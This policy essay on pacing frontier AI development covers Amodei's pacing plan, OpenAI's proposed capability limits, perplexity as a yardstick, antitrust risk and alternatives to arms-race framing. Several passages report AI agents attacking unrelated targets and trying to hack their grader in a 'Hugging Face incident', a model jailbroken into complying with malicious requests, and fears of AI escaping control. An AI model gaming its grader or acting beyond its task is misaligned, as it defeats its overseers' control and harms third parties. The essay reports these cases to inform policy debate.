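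The timing gives some reason for suspicion. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81 billion in what Ortutay calls the largest initial public offering on record. Announcing the delay 11 days earlier might have reduced what investors were willing to pay. On the other hand, the company now has shareholders who can punish it for falling behind. Only Anthropic knows whether the model would have been ready for pretraining in November.

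### Amodei's plan and the American lead

The November delay followed a proposal Amodei published in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that he thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave.

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, because it was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He feared that in 6–12 months a similar group could take over computers across the entire internet.

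Neither reason is about how people describe AI. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei had called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He still believed a version of this in September, so if his own account is accurate, new evidence about the technology is more likely to have changed his mind than a new view of the rivalry.

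His plan for pacing has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.
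3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying that everyone complies.

The second step has a condition. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, he expects the Chinese projects to pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are avoiding and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

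This condition leaves much less time than Amodei wants. He writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, but most estimates put the American lead at three to eight months. To gain a year, the United States would need either a longer lead or China's agreement to slow down too.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay, besides proposing a slowdown, asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. As the title suggests, Beijing did not welcome the plan. The restrictions could persuade China to negotiate, since it would have more to gain from a deal, but they could also convince its leaders that the slowdown is meant to keep China behind.

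Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the condition is less restrictive than it looks. He thinks the most important American advantage is computing power, which he puts at about nine to one, rather than the few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, since adding computers speeds up research less than proportionally. The United States could therefore use some of its lead for safety work and still match Chinese research with a fraction of its chips.

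Parrack adds that pacing may cause no net delay if it prevents accidents like those that set OpenAI back by weeks or months. That is plausible for small delays, and it resembles what happened to Boeing. However, his calculation assumes that export controls hold and that China does not steal American models. He acknowledges that the lead can't be relied on until American companies improve their security.

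Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that the word "lead" is vague. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories using AI, better drones or stronger defences against hacking. He also warns that a very large American lead could make China think its chance to act is running out, and so prompt it to attack Taiwan or American AI projects. If he is right, an American government that extends its lead to gain time for safety could make a war more likely.

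Some Chinese developers also think they have no choice but to compete. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level programs that run a model's calculations on chips. Liu expected AI to match him at this work within six months or a year. But he reasoned that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still improve and end his career anyway, so he had to join "the cruel arms race". He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to give everyone access to the best AI.

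Liu was explaining his own choice, not DeepSeek's policy, but his reasoning is the same as Anthropic's in February and would be just as persuasive to a researcher at any other company. It also mixes all three framings, since he describes an arms race between companies to build machines that will replace him.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

A few hours after Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards.

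OpenAI's statement described preserving human control as both "the reason to keep building AI" and the reason for limits. This uses the human-versus-machine framing to argue for restraint, because it treats the gap between machines and people as something to control instead of maximise.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI offered to stop competing with a careful rival, which it could do alone. The proposal asked all its rivals to accept the same limits, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without inspections or penalties, the limits would do as little to resolve a prisoner's dilemma as the White House accord.

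According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Altman had earlier told a conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. The clause that OpenAI adopted in April 2025 did allow such dependence, under certain conditions.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability needs a way to measure it. A week before Altman and Brockman's statement, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually come next, its average error, called the loss, is

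loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4 and a loss of about 1.39. Better predictions lower both numbers.

Stanciuc reports that OpenAI published a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and scores below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be logarithms of perplexity, because perplexity itself can't be lower than 1. Pachocki wanted companies to promise not to pass shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for monitoring them.

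Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. He considers the loss an excellent research tool, but thinks that basing a limit on it has drawbacks, which a complete pacing system would need to make up for. He notes that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.

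A limit on pretraining alone could lead companies to do more reinforcement learning, which the limit does not measure, while giving the public the impression that AI development had slowed. A company might also find a way to train a model that predicts ordinary text slightly worse but is no less useful.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that scores on a general index of ability rose 52% as fast among open-weight models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If this also holds for proprietary models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

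Ivanov is unsure whether the result would carry over, especially once later training was the only way companies could improve their models. They would then put all their effort into it, so the real slowdown could be smaller. But even a modest slowdown would be longer than any of the pauses in 2026. Pachocki proposed using perplexity as one of several measurements, and it might be useful in that role.

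### Who should set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks AI companies should not be designing these rules at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But he argues that Amodei puts his business ahead of his concern, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also says the proposals all benefit Anthropic, since the rest of the industry would have to adopt practices Anthropic already follows.

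Karpf's most specific criticism concerns the outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that those have influence because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

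In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. According to Ortutay, government agencies or organisations they license would carry out mandatory tests, and the law would block the training or release of models whose capabilities had outgrown their safeguards.

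Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the law. These requests would be strange from a company that only wanted to regulate itself, although Anthropic might still find such a law less burdensome than its competitors would.

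OpenAI also accepts Karpf's principle, at least in writing. Its document *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group". But until a law exists, Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait whenever it likes, and OpenAI can decide how long its next pause lasts.

### What outsiders can see

Companies chose to announce all the pauses and delays described here. Outsiders don't know how often managers considered a delay and rejected it, or whether they mentioned China when they did. The public record therefore probably makes companies look more careful than they are. News reports based on accounts from unhappy employees have the opposite bias.

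Companies have begun to release more information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The last measure could be especially useful because it would show when a company that talks about safety is moving its chips to other work. But Anthropic itself chose these measures and supplied the first figures.

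Competition also limits what independent evaluators can publish. METR got unusually good access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could "accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is hard to judge from outside. Helping rivals speed up would harm pacing as well as Anthropic's business, so a company that cared only about safety might have removed some of the same material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions in general terms, but readers have to take much of the evidence behind those conclusions on trust.

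## Arguments for and against describing AI development differently

Reframing means replacing one description of AI development with another to change decisions. The fullest recent case for it is *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), from Cambridge University. It brings together academics, entrepreneurs and former officials who think the idea of an arms race between the United States and China distorts AI policy.

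Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges the United States to build a long lead over China, but it also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. People who object to the word can therefore still disagree about what governments and companies should do.

### Arguments for a new description

Describing AI development as a race may create one. Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project and used to run policy at DeepMind, argues that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly. Because nobody knows where the finish line is, she says, their only rule will be "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (quoted in Computer Weekly). Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that the metaphor creates a security dilemma in this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that China does not yet appear determined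 to race to superintelligence, and warns that the United States could provoke it into starting.

However, China's 2017 plan already aimed for a lead in AI, so its leaders did not need American speeches to want one. They probably learn more about American intentions from limits on chip sales than from any metaphor. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's summary of *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the war studies professor Lawrence Freedman shows in his Cambridge essay that domestic pressures can drive competition between states as much as strategic need does. If American politicians and companies benefit from the race at home, gentler language towards Beijing will not make them stop racing.

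Racing also makes sense only if somebody can win. The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that nobody can win an AI race for long, because knowledge about AI leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also copy each other directly. Anthropic has documented over 16 million exchanges in which three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to learn from its models. A developer that skips a month of testing to get ahead may therefore speed up its rivals too.

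Arbel and Tokson concede, though, that countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, which depend on factories and practical know-how. AI leads might also last longer if companies protected their models better. The bigger doubt is whether AI could improve itself too quickly for anyone to catch up, the possible finish line discussed earlier. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. This forecast is reasonable, but a government that fears it is wrong still has a reason to hurry.

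*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away solutions to the problem of control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It didn't need to trust the Soviet government to do this, because better locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer too.

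But a shared danger restrains only people who believe in it and fear it more than they fear losing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, far below the double-digit risk that officials in an AI race might tolerate. The Cold War example also involved sharing a safety method, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a country than slowing down, so the shared danger is a better argument for joint research than for a joint pause.

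Finally, the metaphor may push other countries into picking a side, the economist Diane Coyle argues in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026). She thinks people mistake a rivalry between American and Chinese companies for one between nations. In her view, a country like Britain would do better to work out which chips, data and models it could lose access to, and to reduce its dependence on them. Vietnam, for example, combines a domestic AI company and research on its own language models with foreign partnerships.

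However, countries also face pressure to pick a side for reasons other than the race metaphor. Coyle herself describes how the United States uses its control of key infrastructure to punish countries that defy it. In another of the essays, Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, warns that middle powers can lose influence if they become complacent about technological change. A government that rejects the idea of a race and then neglects AI would have little say over safety standards in any country.

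### Arguments against it

The simplest objection is that the rivalry is real whatever people call it. Harding accepts that competition between nations over AI is inevitable. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that agreements would do little to limit this competition and would probably hurt the United States more. It says China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. If so, a friendlier description could lead the more law-abiding country to become less cautious.

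This is a good argument for checking whether China keeps its promises, but a poor one for describing AI development as a race. A government can restrict chip sales and demand inspections without using the race framing to decide how long companies should test their models. Trade is also an imperfect precedent, because a country that cheats on a trade agreement usually gains, while one that loses control of its AI does not. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent, because the Soviet Union ran it despite the danger to itself.

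Anthropic's case for democratic leadership is stronger. Dictators have always needed police, censors and informers, who can refuse orders. Powerful AI could do their work and remove one of the main limits on repression. The Chinese government already uses AI for censorship and surveillance in Xinjiang, and a lead in AI would help it spread these methods abroad.

Anthropic also argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies and governments on both sides will be afraid to delay. It therefore wants democracies to have a lead of 12–24 months, and thinks talks with China would be most productive if the United States were far ahead. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

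Critics of this argument doubt that the United States would use its lead well. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control, and that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026) similarly argues that the biggest risk is the government with the most powerful AI becoming "the bad guy itself". Roy Austin, a law school AI director who contributed to the Cambridge collection, fears that racing will erode the civil rights and democratic values that the lead is supposed to protect.

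Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, shares Bauschard's worry that a growing American lead could provoke China to act against Taiwan. He compares the present to 1945–49, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks China might claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a first step towards controlling the island's chip factories. But he partly agrees with Anthropic about negotiations. The Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up, whereas he thinks China needs to discuss them now because it is behind and vulnerable.

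The danger of an authoritarian state leading in AI is a good reason to control chip exports and protect models from theft, but a much weaker reason to test less, because by the estimates discussed earlier, testing uses up only a small part of the American lead.

Competition also limits concentrated power. If two governments and a few companies jointly decided who may build advanced AI, nobody else could easily challenge them. Even ordinary safety rules might shut out newcomers. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* claims that only rich companies could afford independent testing. Scott Alexander allowed $25 million for a large company's tests, which would be 0.1% of the budget for a developer spending $25 billion on a model, but a quarter of the budget for a start-up with $100 million to spend.

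Rules can avoid this by applying only to the largest developers, as California's SB 53 mostly does. Amodei says Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026). Competition protects people from concentrated power only while nobody wins, so people who urge their country to gain a decisive strategic advantage are asking for an extreme concentration of power.

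The last objection is that cooperation between companies can become collusion. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Just over a week later, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It concerns possible harm to paying subscribers, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026).

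It is reasonable to be suspicious when AI companies ask for an antitrust exemption, because companies that want to sell less at higher prices can claim to be serving the public. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts ordinarily condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger public safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the AI companies' request a ruse.

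Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself when to pause, more if each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests can trigger pauses, and the most if the companies formally agree to pause together. Ferguson proposes something close to this last option, a binding agreement between all the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation. Felstead would prefer a statute requiring developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The collusion objection is therefore a reason to leave joint pauses to legislators. It applies much less to sharing safety research, which doesn't limit what anyone sells.

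### What to say instead

Critics of race talk have proposed several replacements. The table shows which framing each would replace and the main decision it could change.

| Description of AI development | Framing it replaces | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| A space race with rules | Military | Whether rival governments agree on limits while competing |
| Shared safety, as in aviation | Economic | Whether companies share accident reports and accept outside tests |
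| Deterrence | Part of the military framing | Whether a government starts a crash programme to build superintelligence |
| A race to the top | Economic | Whether a company adopts a costly safety practice |
| A normal technology | Military and cognitive | Whether regulators weigh costs and benefits as they do for drugs or cars |
| Support for human thinking | Cognitive | Which abilities developers build and measure |

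Harding prefers the space race as an analogy for AI development because it shows that diplomacy can turn a dangerous rivalry into one with rules. But the Trump administration's AI Action Plan uses the same analogy to argue for winning the AI race. Someone who uses the analogy can't control which lesson the audience takes from it.

Rules may also mean less than they seem to. The United Nations affirmed the peaceful use of outer space in 1958, but IAI's *Peace in space is a fiction we can't afford* explains that "peaceful" came to mean roughly "not openly aggressive". Countries kept using satellites for military purposes, and some of these satellites made the world safer by reinforcing arms control agreements and reducing the risk of a surprise attack. Governments could stretch a promise of "safe" AI in the same way, and catching them would be harder because a satellite can photograph a data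 centre but not the model inside it.

The entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox recommends aviation as a model. Airlines and manufacturers test and review every new tool, and she credits the industry's safety to decades of shared vigilance and learning from mistakes. Ferguson emphasises that the Federal Aviation Administration provides the enforcement power. He quotes Andy Hall's list of what such systems need, including independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and a regulator, insurer or court to back up the experts' judgments.

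David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has mocked this kind of regulation as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. A more serious problem is that much of what we know about aviation safety came from crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of AI improving itself without risking disaster. The aviation model therefore suits AI agents that break into computers better than AI that might permanently escape control. The 737 MAX also shows that enforcement can weaken when a regulator leaves the checking to the manufacturer.

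### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the comparison with ordinary technology and want governments to treat AI as a matter of national security, but they don't think any country can safely try to win. If one seemed close to dominating the others, or to losing control of its AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

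A worried state would start with espionage. It might then secretly corrupt a rival's training data, openly attack the computers or power supply of a data centre, and finally bomb it. To keep the threat from causing a war, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states make clear what would provoke each response, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections. AI systems might inspect the sites and report only whether each one followed the rules, so that neither side learned the other's secrets.

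Deterrence could remove much of the reason to hurry. Suppose a government thinks a crash programme has a 50% chance of giving it a decisive advantage if nobody interferes. If it also believes a rival would have a 90% chance of sabotaging the programme, its estimated chance of success falls to 5%. The government may then prefer to spend the money elsewhere, even if it remains just as hostile.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a threat to sabotage a rival's AI development is unlikely to be credible. A country would probably not attack a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and cyberattacks might not be enough. AI progress is also much harder to measure than missiles are to count, so a state may act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a system that isn't dangerous if it acts early. Preparing to sabotage a rival's data centres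 could itself look like preparing for war, creating a security dilemma.

### The race to the top

Amodei explains the race to the top with an example from hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have said this. He sees similar effects with customers and the media.

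He says this means showing that a practice is possible and putting competitors who don't adopt it at a disadvantage, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also accepts that the race to the bottom is very real.

A rival has a financial reason to adopt X if

n × v > k

A company should adopt X if the good recruits it loses each year for lack of X are worth more to it than X's annual cost. Suppose X costs $20 million a year and each recruit is worth $3 million. A company that loses ten recruits a year loses $30 million, so it should adopt X. If it loses only four, it loses $12 million and is better off without X.

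Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company but still works to some extent for others, and the formula supports him. A careful company has to attract recruits its rivals want, which it can do from second or third place with good pay and interesting work. If it falls far behind, n may become too small, but if it takes the lead, it also speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits. The race to the top therefore gives a careful company a much stronger reason to stay competitive than to be first.

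The evidence for the hiring effect comes mainly from Amodei, and the claim reflects well on his company. The public record is at least consistent with it, since OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic published its scaling policy. But one company after another also adopted the clauses about rivals described earlier, so companies may be copying each other's exceptions as well as their precautions.

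The race to the top could also fail because recruits and customers reward only what they can see. A company might publish an impressive safety policy, which is easy to do, and still give its testers only a week. Outside evaluators would help because they could tell recruits whether a company follows its policy.

### A normal technology, or a tool for thought

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor popularised the idea of AI as a "normal technology". Arbel and Tokson take a similar approach to regulation. They see an American lead in AI as worth having, but no different in kind from a lead in any other competitive industry, so they think governments should weigh the costs and benefits of AI rules as they do for medicines, power plants, chemicals and cars. Coyle, like Jeffrey Ding, compares AI to electricity.

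This description would make it harder to dismiss a safety rule just by mentioning China. It doesn't imply that AI needs little regulation, since governments regulate medicines strictly without considering them an alien intelligence. But cost-benefit analysis depends on estimates of harm, and there is no record of the worst accidents AI might cause, so a regulator who counts only past harms could badly underestimate the benefit of testing. If the accident in the earlier testing decision would cost $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the same month of testing would save an expected $100 billion.

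Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that comparing AI to electricity or software understates its potential for mass destruction. Arbel and Tokson don't treat superintelligence as a normal technology either, and say that deploying it before solving alignment would be extraordinarily reckless. Their approach works best for current AI, with stricter rules ready for systems that could do irreversible damage.

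Describing AI as support for human thinking would shift attention from whether AI outperforms people to whether it helps them. Developers might then spend more on testing people and AI together and on making mistakes easier to notice. Ferguson cites Seb Krier's argument that people will keep a comparative advantage as long as a person working with AGI does even slightly better than AGI alone.

That condition may not hold for long. In the experiments described earlier, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Ferguson also cites Matthew Lowenstein's comparison with horses, which flourished while people needed them. The number of American farm horses fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974, after engines took over their work. The comparison is imperfect, since people, unlike horses, can vote and own shares. But a company could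 keep calling its AI an assistant long after the human supervisor had stopped adding anything, and the friendly description would then hide the lack of oversight.

### Whether new words are enough

The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause is a discouraging precedent. Felstead notes that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no company paused. None could be confident that the others would follow. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that Altman was talking about pacing development after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By the end of November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some of their work. The language and the behaviour changed together, but the accidents probably explain much of both changes.

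Anthropic's *2028* shows that a change of vocabulary can achieve little. The paper explains why "race" is misleading, then describes the competition as "in large part a race for compute" (computing power). Its recommendations include tighter chip controls, a crackdown on copying and more exports of American AI. These may be good policies, but a government that calls AI a race could adopt all of them.

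Cold War governments relied on practical measures, rather than better descriptions, to manage nuclear weapons. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) lists these measures as treaties, inspections, early-warning systems and export controls. AI may need different ones. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes the argument that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. One proposed alternative is an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

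American companies face an antitrust problem if they try to act on a different framing by themselves. Felstead observes that commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but also help to prove that competitors made an agreement. A pause without these measures is legally safer, but rivals have less reason to trust it.

The formal models suggest that cooperative language has a real chance of working on its own only in an assurance game, not in a prisoner's dilemma. Even in an assurance game, a developer that intends to race can use the same language as a careful one, so the confidence this language creates may not last without some way to check whether developers mean it.

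Describing AI development differently could still help to pass a law that changes the incentives. Arbel and Tokson argue that safety standards, pacing and international agreements become easier to consider once people stop asking who will win the race. This seems most plausible for legislators who are worried about AI accidents but reluctant to act because of China, as Mike Johnson said he was in September 2026. A legislator who opposes regulation for other reasons would probably vote the same way however AI development was described.
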